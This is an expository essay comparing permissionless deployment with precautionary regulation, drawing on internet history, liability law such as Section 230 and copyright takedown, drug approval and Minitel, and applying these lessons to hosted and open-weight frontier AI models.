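# Permissionless deployment and frontier AI safety: lessons from the internet, app stores, drugs and biotechnology

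## What permissionless deployment means

Permissionless deployment means releasing a new product without anyone's prior approval. If the product does harm, its maker, the courts or the authorities deal with it afterwards. Most websites and much software are released this way. Under the opposite approach, a precautionary regime, a product stays off the market until its maker shows that it meets a safety standard. New medicines, for example, fall under approval regulation, a strict form of precaution that requires testing and lets a regulator refuse release based on the results.

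People in technology policy have debated the choice between the two norms since businesses moved onto the internet in the 1990s, and the debate now extends to artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject more often say "permissionless innovation", a broader term that covers tinkering and experiment as well as release.

### Four questions to ask of a release

It helps to ask four questions about any release: who decides whether to allow it, what evidence they need beforehand, who pays if it does harm, and whether anyone can undo it.

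Under permissionless deployment, someone who builds a website where neighbours swap recipes decides when to launch it. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the internet engineer Leslie Daigle (2014) asked whom the maker of a new online service has to consult before launch and answered "No one," assuming that the service would respect technical standards and local law. The builder also decides how much to test the site, since nobody will ask to see the results. If thieves steal users' passwords, the victims can complain or sue, but some will simply bear the loss. The owner can take the site down the same afternoon, but this does not undo the theft.

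For a new pill, almost all the answers are different. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell it, and the company must first run trials in people and submit the data. Approval does not settle who pays for harm, and injured patients may still sue. The maker can withdraw the drug from pharmacies, and the remaining supply soon runs out because each tablet works only once, but the drug can't be removed from people who have already taken it. Recall therefore means withdrawing a product to stop further harm. It does not include repairing harm already done, which is often impossible.

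Many rules are stricter than those for websites but looser than those for drugs. Even Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and leading advocate of permissionless innovation, describes this middle ground in the Technology Liberation Front's *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017). He puts permissionless innovation at one end of a spectrum. Many FDA rules are near the other end because they ban a product until its maker proves it is safe. US agencies for road and product safety are less restrictive, setting standards and backing them with recalls. Labelling laws and public education campaigns are less restrictive still. Inventors who need no licence still face product liability suits, insurers, consumer protection agencies and bad press. Thierer writes that a mix of planning before release and remedies after it is "already at work today", and he expects it to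 last.

This is a real concession, but it is narrower than it sounds. Thierer welcomes precautions, including voluntary codes, as long as they do not become formal regulation. By default, he resists state-controlled gates, where a gate is any point at which someone other than the developer can stop or delay a release.

### Whose permission?

The people who popularized "permissionless innovation" had different gatekeepers in mind. Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocols that carry internet traffic, worried about the companies that own the networks. In his *Prepared Statement of Vinton G. Cerf* (2006), given to a US Senate committee while he was a Google executive, he spoke of "innovation without permission" on a network where Tim Berners-Lee could release the World Wide Web without asking any network owner. On cable television and the old telephone system, the operator decided what customers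 could have.

Cerf thought that this freedom to build on top of the carriers' networks depended on regulating the carriers as well as on good engineering. Federal rules had long required telephone companies to let customers reach any internet provider with any device, but in 2005 the regulator dropped those safeguards for broadband carriers. One telephone company, Madison River, had already blocked its customers from using rival internet calling services.

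*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) cites Cerf on the economic benefits of permissionless innovation but uses the term differently, to mean freedom from regulators. Its "permission question" is whether inventors must "seek the blessing of public officials" before they release anything. Thierer argues that experimentation "should generally be permitted by default". In his view, anyone who wants to stop a product in advance must make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Otherwise, people can deal with problems as they arise.

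The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, objected to the mixing of the two. Renting a shop takes a landlord's permission, he pointed out, and nobody complains that landlords stifle innovation. Paying to use someone's network or someone's copyrighted work looked to him like the same sort of bargain. He had to add an update after learning that Cerf had coined the phrase with private obstacles in mind, which made Manne's own version the "bastardized" one. He kept his view of what the phrase ought to mean. (Thierer, in a 2017 talk on the Technology Liberation Front blog, said he could not establish who used it first. Some people credit the computer scientist Grace Hopper, who said that forgiveness is easier to get than permission, but he found no sign that she ever used the phrase.)

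Manne is right that a contract differs from a licence, but he also allows that private permission might be a problem where "a true monopolist" demands it. Cerf's complaint came close to that exception. He cited the regulator's 2004 analysis, in which only 53 percent of Americans could choose between cable and telephone-line broadband, 28 percent had one option and 19 percent had none. Many broadband customers, and the services trying to reach them, lacked the alternatives that a shopkeeper usually has when choosing a landlord.

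Confusing the two senses matters in practice because they can support opposite policies. Verizon, a network owner, and Cerf both defended permissionless innovation but took opposite positions on carriers' duties. Verizon's post *Permissionless innovation on the internet* praises the federal orders that kept traditional common-carrier duties off broadband, saying they freed engineers from having to ask regulators for permission. Cerf had told the Senate that removing the carriers' duties put the internet's future in jeopardy.

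Cerf also used the phrase against governments in *Keep the Internet Open* (2012), when some states wanted the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to regulate the internet. The chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, combined both senses in one sentence of the IETF's *Permissionless Innovation* (2013), observing that Facebook started without a permit, without building a new network and without negotiating with other companies.

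Permissionless deployment in the full sense needs both freedoms, and a product can have one without the other. For example, a phone app that no regulator examines may still need the consent of the company that runs the app store. Such a company is a private gatekeeper that decides which products reach its users.

### The case for each default

Thierer's case rests largely on the claim that nobody can foresee most of what a technology will do, good or bad, so people have to learn by using it and then adapt. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that a strict precautionary rule would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all "pretty damn risky" early on, and that only repeated failure and correction made them safer. A ban also harms people when it delays an invention that would have reduced existing hazards.

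Thierer also argues, in the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), that a policy built on fears of the worst case guarantees that "best-case scenarios will never come about". One of his examples is 23andMe, which sold a $99 home genetic test. In 2013 the FDA ordered the company to stop marketing the test's health information, and later let only a limited version back on sale. People who lose a product this way seldom know what they have lost, so unlike the victims of a bad product, they rarely protest.

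The transport examples are somewhat persuasive, but the errors in them did limited harm, and trial and error works when someone is left to try again. After a faulty aircraft design kills the people on board, investigators study the wreck and the next design is better.

The case for precaution begins with the fact that regulators have often waited for proof of harm and received it too late, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts for asbestos and lung disease. The precautionary principle is the general answer to such cases, and its versions vary widely in strength. Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is fairly mild. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective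 measures. A 1998 statement by scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, goes much further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Blocking a drug may kill patients who needed it, and approving it may kill others, so a rule against any risk of harm forbids both. In *Precautions & nature*, he counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, not all of them compatible.

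Philosophers have tried to rescue the idea by narrowing it. One candidate is the maximin rule, which tells the chooser to compare the worst outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a small example why this fails as a general rule. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, since 6 beats 5, and so gives up a possible 15 to protect a single point. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

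- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- Gains above the guaranteed minimum matter relatively little.
- The rejected options include an outcome that nobody could accept.
- The threat is realistic.

The recipe website plainly fails this test, because its worst outcome is tolerable. So do most new products.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, want near-certainty of safety before anyone takes a risk of what they call ruin, meaning total and irreversible failure of a system. A one percent chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that takes it a hundred separate times has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving, and later successes can't make up for ruin. They put genetically modified organisms in this class of risk but leave nuclear power out, because they consider its harms limited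 and better understood.

Thierer's position is closer to this than his slogans suggest. In his book, he accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and says precaution might make sense where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The disagreement is over "highly probable" and "immediate". There is little evidence of how likely a disaster is if it has never happened, so whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose the argument. Thierer puts that burden on the people who want to stop a release, while Taleb and colleagues put it on the people who want to go ahead.

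### Frontier AI, hosted and open-weight

The same dispute has reached AI policy, where the arguments are sometimes more heated than careful. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes a white paper in which Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain treat precaution as little better than luddism. Knowing what the release of an AI system involves helps in judging the dispute.

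Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by feeding a very large amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure repeatedly changes the numbers to improve the network's outputs. The final numbers are called weights. A model may have hundreds of billions of them, stored in computer files. Anyone with these files and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further.

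In a hosted release, a company lets the public use a model but keeps the model's files to itself. ChatGPT is the best-known example. The user's question goes to the company's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download.

The two differ greatly in whether anyone can undo the release. The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, tighten its safeguards overnight, close an abuser's account or switch the model off. These measures depend on the company noticing the problem and being willing to lose the business, and thieves might steal the model's files. Even so, a hosted model resembles the recipe website in this respect.

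An open-weight release is harder to withdraw than a website or a pill. The developer can delete its download page, but by then copies will be on machines it does not control and cannot list. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. When a drug company stops production, the remaining tablets eventually run out, but model files do not wear out with use, and everyone who has one can make more. A later fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

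The same property makes open weights attractive to people who share Cerf's worry. A business that builds its product on a hosted model depends on the developer, who may raise the price, change the model or cut the business off. The developer may have needed nobody's approval to launch, but it is now a private gatekeeper for everyone downstream. A business that has downloaded the weights is free of that dependence because nobody can take the files back, which is also why a recall would fail.

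## How the internet came to need no permission

When Cerf praised innovation without permission in 2006, the conditions for it were fairly new. In the mid-1960s AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, and outsiders with ideas for it faced barriers almost everywhere. The company barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. It also restricted uses of its lines, such as sharing them or reselling the service, and anyone who wanted to link distant computers needed those lines. Over the next thirty years a regulator, a few engineers and a government science agency removed the barriers one at a time, though not always to encourage innovation.

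### Opening the telephone network

The ban on outside equipment was the first restriction to end. Thomas Carter, an inventor in Dallas, made the Carterfone, a cradle that relayed voices between a telephone handset and a two-way radio so that a caller could talk to someone far from any phone line. He sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned its customers that they would be penalized for using one. Carter complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting. AT&T replied that it was responsible for the whole system and so needed absolute control over every part of it.

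The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the ban because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". Telephone companies could still set reasonable technical standards and block devices that did damage, but the burden of proof was now on them. Thierer also wants the burden to fall on the party that wants to stop something, though here that party was a private monopoly and a regulator had to shift the burden.

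AT&T relaxed its rules slowly. Its revised terms still barred customers from supplying their own units for signalling to the network, and objectors told the FCC that this again presumed harm. State regulators, however, studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and announced in 1973 that it had clearly hurt the quality of telephone service, according to History of Computer Communications. AT&T had supplied the data and hoped to see Carterfone reversed, so the finding deserves some suspicion. Still, the objection was reasonable, because faulty equipment can disturb a shared line.

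In 1975 the FCC adopted rules known as Part 68, which set technical limits and a registration procedure for devices connected to the phone network. In *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, the FCC lawyer Jason Oxman (1999) writes that manufacturers could then build devices "without seeking prior permission". This is slightly imprecise, since manufacturers still had to register their products, but the standards were public and a competitor no longer decided whether a device met them. The rules let people buy a modem, which turns a computer's data into sounds that a phone line can carry, and plug it in at home.

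The FCC also had to decide whether to regulate computer services that ran over telephone lines as telephone services. It opened an inquiry in 1966 and decided in 1971 not to. A second inquiry ended in 1980 with a lasting distinction between "basic" service, which moved information from one place to another and stayed regulated, and "enhanced" service, which processed or stored the information along the way and which the FCC did not regulate. Oxman compares the phone line to an oil pipeline and the internet provider to a refinery in the middle of it. Telephone companies could offer enhanced services too, but at first only through a separate affiliate, and they had to sell transmission to competing providers on equal terms.

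In 1983 the FCC exempted data services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local phone companies. Internet providers could therefore rent ordinary business lines, and by the late 1990s their customers could stay online as long as they liked for about $20 a month.

These rulings let people build services freely by restricting the companies that owned the wires. In *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, the legal scholar John Blevins (2016) argues that the famous inquiries get too much credit. He says lesser-known proceedings of the 1960s and 1970s did more, because they let customers attach devices, connect private networks and resell capacity, and exposed AT&T to the threat of competition. He concludes that the open internet depended on "aggressive regulatory enforcement" of the carriers and that the "light touch" is a myth.

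### A network that does not inspect its traffic

Access to the wires would have been much less useful if every new service had required changes inside the network. An engineering argument helped prevent that. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which jobs a network should do and which it should leave to the computers at either end. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk, the network carries it in small blocks of data (packets), and a program on B writes it to B's disk. The file can be damaged on either disk, in either machine's memory or in transit.

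Even if the network's designers spent heavily to guarantee perfect delivery, the disks and memory could still corrupt the file, so a careful program has to check the result anyway. After B has stored the file, it reads its copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) and sends it to A. If this differs from A's checksum, A sends the file again. With this check in place, the network's guarantee only makes second attempts rarer.

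Programmers at MIT assumed that their data was safe because their network checked it on each hop between machines. But one machine along the route was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while the data sat in its memory, where nothing checked it. The fault gradually corrupted the source code of an operating system, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

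Saltzer and his co-authors thought some reliability inside the network was worthwhile. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 500 packets arrives whole less than one percent of the time. They called the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. It concerns performance and correctness, and does not address who should be allowed to launch a product.

The freedom to launch applications without permission was a by-product of the internet's simple core. Clark and Blumenthal (2000), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, explain that a network with only simple, general functions at its core can carry a new application without any change to that core. When Berners-Lee released the Web, it needed new software only on the computers that held pages and those that displayed them. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, handled web pages the same way as email.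 If the Web had needed a new router feature, he would have had to persuade the routers' owners to install it.

Some writers consider this story too simple. *Designed for Change* (2009), a report that opposes strict rules on how carriers manage traffic, agrees that anyone can put a program on the internet cheaply but disputes that a single design decision made this possible. That seems right, because the telephone rulings also helped, and the main American network was closed to most business until the 1990s, whatever its design.

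### Letting business in

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, set up NSFNET in the mid-1980s to connect supercomputer centres and universities. Its rules on acceptable use in force in June 1992 allowed research, teaching and even announcements of new products for researchers, "but not advertising of any kind", and barred most other profit-making activity (NSF, 1992).

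In practice, the restrictions on commercial use had already loosened. John Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls that after a change in 1991 he and his colleagues stopped asking prospective customers what research or teaching they wanted a connection for. Commercial networks also got around the restrictions by setting up an exchange in 1991 where they could pass traffic to each other directly, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*. No regulator set the terms on which they connected.

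The NSF then stopped running a backbone. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes how regional networks moved to commercial providers before the shutdown on 30 April 1995, though none met the deadline of 31 October 1994. After the shutdown, no one could ask about a user's purpose on behalf of the whole network.

The Clinton administration made this official policy in July 1997. The first two principles of the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* are "The private sector should lead" and "Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce." Under the second, governments should refrain from imposing unnecessary new regulations, bureaucratic procedures and taxes on online business. The framework gives governments some roles, such as preventing fraud and protecting competition and privacy, but it mostly recommends allowing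 products onto the market and then monitoring them. For new electronic payment systems, it recommends monitoring experiments case by case. In his *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), Clinton told federal agencies to follow the framework's principles and gave industry twelve months to develop its own effective privacy codes.

### What the design left out

The examples in the 1984 paper assume that the computers at both ends work together to complete the transfer. Clark, who co-wrote it, conceded with Blumenthal in 2000 that this no longer held. The flaw went back to the internet's original goals. In a talk, the network engineer Scott Bradner (2006) listed these goals, from surviving failures to easy attachment, and noted that security was not among them. Because the network carries anything for anyone, it also carries attacks, and nothing in its core checks who sent them.

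On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It got in by guessing passwords and by exploiting flaws in common software, including a debugging mode left open in the mail program on many machines. Morris had tried to limit the spread by having the program check for an existing copy, but he made it ignore the answer one time in seven in case administrators faked the answer. Copies piled up until machines became unusable. A common estimate, not based on a count, is that the program reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

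Morris received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The appeals court that upheld his conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at anywhere from $200 to more than $53,000 per site, which the sites paid themselves. Programmers at several universities published fixes within days, so correction after release worked well in that respect, but the general weakness lasted much longer. One of the worm's methods was to send a program more text than it had reserved room for, so that the excess overwrote the machine's instructions. The Code Red worm of 2001 used the same kind of flaw and infected more than 350,000 machines in a day. A review of the mail program before release might have caught the open debugging mode, but requiring permission would not have stopped Morris, because he would not have submitted his worm for approval.

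Forged email took even longer to address. The standard that engineers wrote in 1982 let the sending computer state any "from" address, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. In the 2000s engineers developed ways to verify the sender's domain, but domain owners gained little from adopting them until receivers also checked. The fix relied on Google and Yahoo, which were large enough to refuse other people's mail but did not start requiring these checks from bulk senders to their users until 2024. By then the FBI was recording $2.9 billion a year in reported losses to business email fraud, some through forged addresses and some through hacked accounts. Those losses fell on the firms that paid fake invoices.

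Routing has the same weakness. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. For most of the internet's history, the neighbours accepted these announcements and passed them on. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered a block on YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom carried it out by announcing YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad, other networks accepted it, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours because of another company's mistake. Signed certificates that state which network may announce which addresses came into use from 2011, but they covered only about half of announced routes by 2024. They do not verify the rest of the path that traffic takes.

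The old research network had something like this check. Harris and Gerich describe a central database that recorded which destinations each regional network could legitimately announce. The operator used it to generate the backbone's settings every two weeks. It was mainly meant to prevent traffic from looping, and it might not have stopped someone determined to lie, but it let one operator reject a wrong announcement. Public registries replaced it in 1995, and providers could choose whether to consult them.

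In all three cases, the people who could most easily have prevented the harm were not the ones who suffered it, which largely explains the delay. Clark and Blumenthal saw that the obvious remedy, more control in the middle of the network, would endanger the openness that made the network useful. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain later predicted that users would tire of the risk and accept locked-down devices.

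### Did the policy cause the growth?

Oxman credits the internet's success partly to the FCC's decision not to regulate data services. The number of computers online grew from about 1.3 million in 1993 to over 16 million four years later. By 1999 more than 6,000 American companies sold dial-up access, and in 1998 American providers earned over $15 billion, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe. Oxman worked for the FCC, so he was judging his own employer, but his comparison with Britain is worth taking seriously. British users paid by the minute for the local call to their provider, and British businesses paid tens of thousands of dollars a year more than American ones for a fast leased line.

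The British comparison doesn't test the effect of requiring permission, however, because British providers were also free to launch services. Their customers paid more for phone calls. Calls were cheaper in America in good part because regulators had kept basic telephone service affordable and exempted internet providers from the per-minute fees.

The 1997 framework also appeared after the growth that people often cite in its favour. NSFNET linked 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 in April 1995, and for much of that period its rules restricted commercial use. The framework could have helped later online commerce, as could the 1996 law known as Section 230, which shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, but neither can explain the growth of the early 1990s. Blevins raises the same problem about the FCC's celebrated 1980 rules, which he thinks reflected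 growth already under way.

The United States also had advantages that did not come from deployment rules. Public money paid for the early networks and much of the research behind them. In *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, Mowery and Simcoe point to a large home market, a varied research community, and policies that weakened the established telephone companies. American start-ups also had access to far more venture capital than European ones. The Web came from a publicly funded physics laboratory in Geneva. In *The Internet as Collective Invention*, Langlois (2015) sees a largely spontaneous process with many uncoordinated government influences, which makes it hard to identify one of them as the cause.

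The better evidence for permissionless deployment comes from the market for internet access. Thousands of firms entered it, although an informed observer in 1992 would have expected a slow and awkward move out of the universities, as the economist Shane Greenstein (2001) notes in *Commercialization of the Internet*, because technologies developed under government management usually need costly adaptation. A provider could start small, with familiar equipment, and try out whatever services local customers might want. Many attempts failed, but the successes went far beyond what anyone would have forecast from researchers' use of the network.

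A licensing office in 1992 would have had only the poor forecasts to rely on, which is an argument for letting people try. But Greenstein also says that the NSF was lucky, since it opened the network just as the Web arrived. Failures in this market also did little harm, because when a small provider went out of business, its customers switched to another.

France took nearly the opposite approach. In 1978 two government researchers, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, proposed a national system that would join computing to the telephone and give entrepreneurs a platform. Engineers in the telephone ministry began rolling it out as Minitel in 1983, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*. Subscribers used a small dedicated terminal that displayed pages of text sent over the phone line. The state agency controlled the data network and could approve or refuse private services on its Kiosque billing system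 (Hart, 1988, *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*).

Official permission does not always stifle invention. Minitel had over 26,000 services by 1995, and Kessler lists train reservations, library catalogues, poetry, motorcycles and babysitters among them. Sex chat had been the main attraction for a time, a use Nora and Minc probably did not intend. *The Minitel*, a reference page, gives the telephone company's estimate that about 25 million people in a country of 60 million used the network at the end of 1999.

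Minitel's approval requirement seems to have mattered less than what services could do once approved. Fox (2022), in *Minitel*, contrasts the French system with the British one, where the same organisation controlled the content and its distribution. France kept the network and terminals in central hands but left the services to others. Sutherland (1991), in *Minitel*, mainly credits the Kiosque tariff for new services. It put the charge on the caller's phone bill and passed part of it to the service, so a newcomer needed approval but not its own way of collecting money.

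Minitel adapted less well. Sutherland called it far more successful than any similar system, so judging central planning by Minitel alone would make it look better than it was. But he also wrote in 1991, before the Web had reached the public, that faster technical change was already causing Minitel problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later noted its limited export markets and France's lag in home computers and internet use. To add pictures or faster connections, Minitel's one owner had to decide to replace equipment across the whole country. An internet user in 1993 who wanted pictures on a page could download a new browser, written by students who had not needed the telephone company's agreement. France Télécom closed Minitel on 30 June 2012.

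## Who pays when a released product does harm

The sites that Morris's worm disabled in 1988 paid for their own repairs, and firms that sent money to email fraudsters mostly bore their own losses. Easy release depends on arrangements like these. If a company had to pay for every harm connected with its product, it might not launch, even if no law required it to get permission first.

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander 2014) describes the risk an investor would have seen in about 2005 in a young company that let millions of people share text, photos and videos. The company needed no licence, but if courts could hold it responsible for its users' posts, the investment "might simply vanish to plaintiffs' lawyers". American law removed much of this risk for websites, and software makers used contracts to remove much of their own.

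### Harm from what users post

An investment firm sued Prodigy, an online service, for $200 million over messages on its bulletin board that the firm said were defamatory. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had advertised its editorial control over the board. The firm dropped the suit in return for an apology, but the ruling discouraged other services from moderating. A service that removed offensive posts risked liability for the ones it missed, which it might have avoided by not reviewing posts at all.

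Congress reversed the ruling in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it also protects services that remove material in good faith. Courts then read the section broadly. A bookshop can be liable if it learns that a book is defamatory and keeps selling it, but in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 also frees websites from this kind of liability. A site can therefore receive a complaint, leave the post up and owe the victim nothing. The judges feared that sites would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about.

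Legal immunity for websites can leave victims to bear serious harm. Someone using a computer in Berlin posted a fake dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, with her home address and phone number. An appeals court called the consequences "utterly deplorable" but ruled that the dating site was immune. Carafano could still sue whoever wrote the profile, if she could find them. Print publishers never had this protection. *Soldier of Fortune* magazine was liable for millions of dollars over an advertisement that led to a murder for hire, and Chander cites a comparison suggesting that an online newspaper would not have been liable.

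Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for what it writes itself, from federal criminal charges or from intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has not covered some claims about sex trafficking. It also does not block some complaints about a product's design. In 2021 an appeals court let the parents of two young men who had died in a high-speed crash sue Snap over a filter that displayed the user's speed. A study that Chander cites found that Section 230 failed as a defence about a third of the time, and that even successful defendants had often spent a year in court.

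The main difficulty in applying Section 230 to chatbots is that it protects companies only from liability for information someone else provided. A chatbot composes its answers, so the company running it has a weaker claim to immunity than a site that displays its users' posts. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have both said it does not cover text generated by AI.

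### Copyright

Copyright owners had stronger legal protection than Carafano did. American law lets a court award between $200 and $150,000 for each work that someone copies illegally, even without proof of loss. A site with millions of users could therefore owe a ruinous amount, and copyright suits put several companies out of business, including the music-sharing service Napster.

In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave sites a way to avoid damages for copyright infringement by their users, through a procedure called notice and takedown. The copyright owner tells the site which work was copied and where the copy is. The site promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it. If the user objects, the site restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner has gone to court. The site must also close the accounts of repeat offenders, and it loses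 its protection if it knows about an infringement and ignores it.

Copyright owners had to search for infringing copies themselves, so sites could still launch without checking every upload. The weakness, which also worried the judges in 1997, is that sites have a reason to comply with doubtful notices, because removing a file costs them almost nothing while keeping it may lead to a lawsuit.

Notice and takedown works only if the company that receives the notice can do something about the harm. The developer of a hosted AI model usually can, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot once people have downloaded it.

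### Harm from the software itself

Section 230 and the copyright rule deal with users' misconduct. When the software itself is faulty, its maker usually relies on the licence that customers accept before using the product. A typical licence supplies the software "as is", with no promise that it works, and limits the maker's liability to the price of the product.

American courts have enforced such terms even when the loss was large. In 1993 the construction company Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 Washington's supreme court nevertheless upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's recovery to the fees it had paid.

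A licence binds only those who accept it, so a patient who never did so can sue the maker if a hospital's software miscalculates a dose. Many open-weight models come with "as is" terms, which protect the publisher from claims by people who download the model, but not necessarily from claims by strangers whom a downloader harms. Victims who lose only money often struggle to recover it, because American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes neither injury nor property damage.

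### Did limited liability help companies grow?

Chander argues that American companies dominate the web partly because other countries put more legal liability on their own companies. European law protected sites that hosted other people's material only until the sites learned that the material was illegal. In 2009 South Korea's supreme court held several web portals liable for defamatory posts and said they had to remove such posts even if the victim had not complained. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they were worried about its copyright law.

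The largest award in the Korean case was only about $5,700. Chander says many such awards might add up, and that a court order to monitor every post could cost a young site more than the damages.

His most convincing example is the opposite case, in which liability kept a product out of the United States. In 44 of its 45 countries, Netflix introduced a feature that showed Facebook users what their friends were watching. It left out the United States because a 1988 law let customers claim at least $2,500 each time a company disclosed their video rentals without permission. A single violation for each of Netflix's roughly 20 million American subscribers would have cost $50 billion. The company and the product were the same everywhere, so it is hard to explain the omission by anything except the law.

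This shows that the threat of damages can stop a release, but not that low liability created Silicon Valley. Chander compares laws and court cases and does not measure how many companies each country gained or lost. The United States also had more venture capital and a large home market, and Naver in South Korea and Mixi in Japan grew under stricter rules. Chander replies that the American giants protect local companies, since a court that condemned the local service would also threaten Google or Facebook. That may explain how they survive now, but Cyworld, a Korean social network, started in 1999, five years before Facebook. Google supported Chander's research with grants, but he acknowledges the drawbacks of the American rules. He compares them to the way nineteenth-century judges reduced industry's liability, which one historian saw as a subsidy paid by the poor.

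The economist Josh Lerner tried to measure the effect by studying an August 2008 ruling by a federal appeals court. The cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record television programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Film and television companies argued that Cablevision would be copying their work. The court held that the customer made the copy, and that playing it back to that customer was not a public performance. Other companies that stored customers' files online could expect similar treatment.

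Lerner compared venture investment in American and European cloud computing companies before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling brought the American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. In *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), he and Greg Rafert also examined French and German rulings that had favoured copyright owners, and found that investment in cloud companies in those countries fell.

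The comparison assumes that American and European investment would have followed similar paths without the ruling. That is a strong assumption, because the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling and Amazon had recently begun renting out computing power. Many cloud companies, such as those selling payroll software, had little to fear from copyright. The French and German results make the comparison more convincing, since an American boom would not explain a fall there. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, commissioned the original study. The figures leave out what copyright owners may have lost, so although they show that investors responded to lower liability, they don't show that the public gained.

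### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Limited liability is easier to defend for some products than for others. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) asked when society should let injured people sue and when it should impose safety rules in advance. He argued that the choice depends on who understands the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether a suit is likely, and what each system costs to run. These factors lead to very different conclusions for a simple phone app and for a frontier AI model that helps someone start an epidemic.

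Liability works well when the maker knows more about the risk than a regulator does, because the prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to use what it knows. An app's developer knows its code, and a regulator would have to study it from scratch. With AI, the knowledge is split between developers and governments. The developer has the model's test results and can see how people use it, although a few American states now require some disclosure. Governments know more about weapons and the people trying to build them. Neither can say with much confidence how likely a model is to help cause an epidemic, so it is unclear whether liability would work well for AI on these grounds.

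A lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $20 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and if it considers only its own money, it will skip the safeguard. A faulty app rarely does damage on this scale, although a small developer may still go bankrupt. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for an epidemic like that.

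Deterrence weakens further if victims are unlikely to sue. In the example above, a one in ten chance of a successful claim would cut the company's expected loss from $5 million to $500,000. App makers are also unlikely to be sued, because few people will hire a lawyer over a stolen password. Class actions and consumer protection agencies exist partly for this reason. After an epidemic, victims would have to show that the attacker had used a particular model and that the model had made a difference. The developer of a hosted model might have records of the conversation, but someone running an open-weight model at home could delete any records. The developer would also argue that the attacker was to blame.

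Courts cost money mainly when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to examine safe products too. When there are millions of apps, this strongly favours liability. Examining frontier models would cost far less in total because only a few companies build them, though delay is also a drawback.

Liability alone therefore works reasonably well for the simple app. For an AI-assisted epidemic, it fails badly because whoever is responsible could not pay for all the harm, and probably also because they might never be sued. Regulation alone would not necessarily do better. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and combining the two methods is generally better than using either alone.

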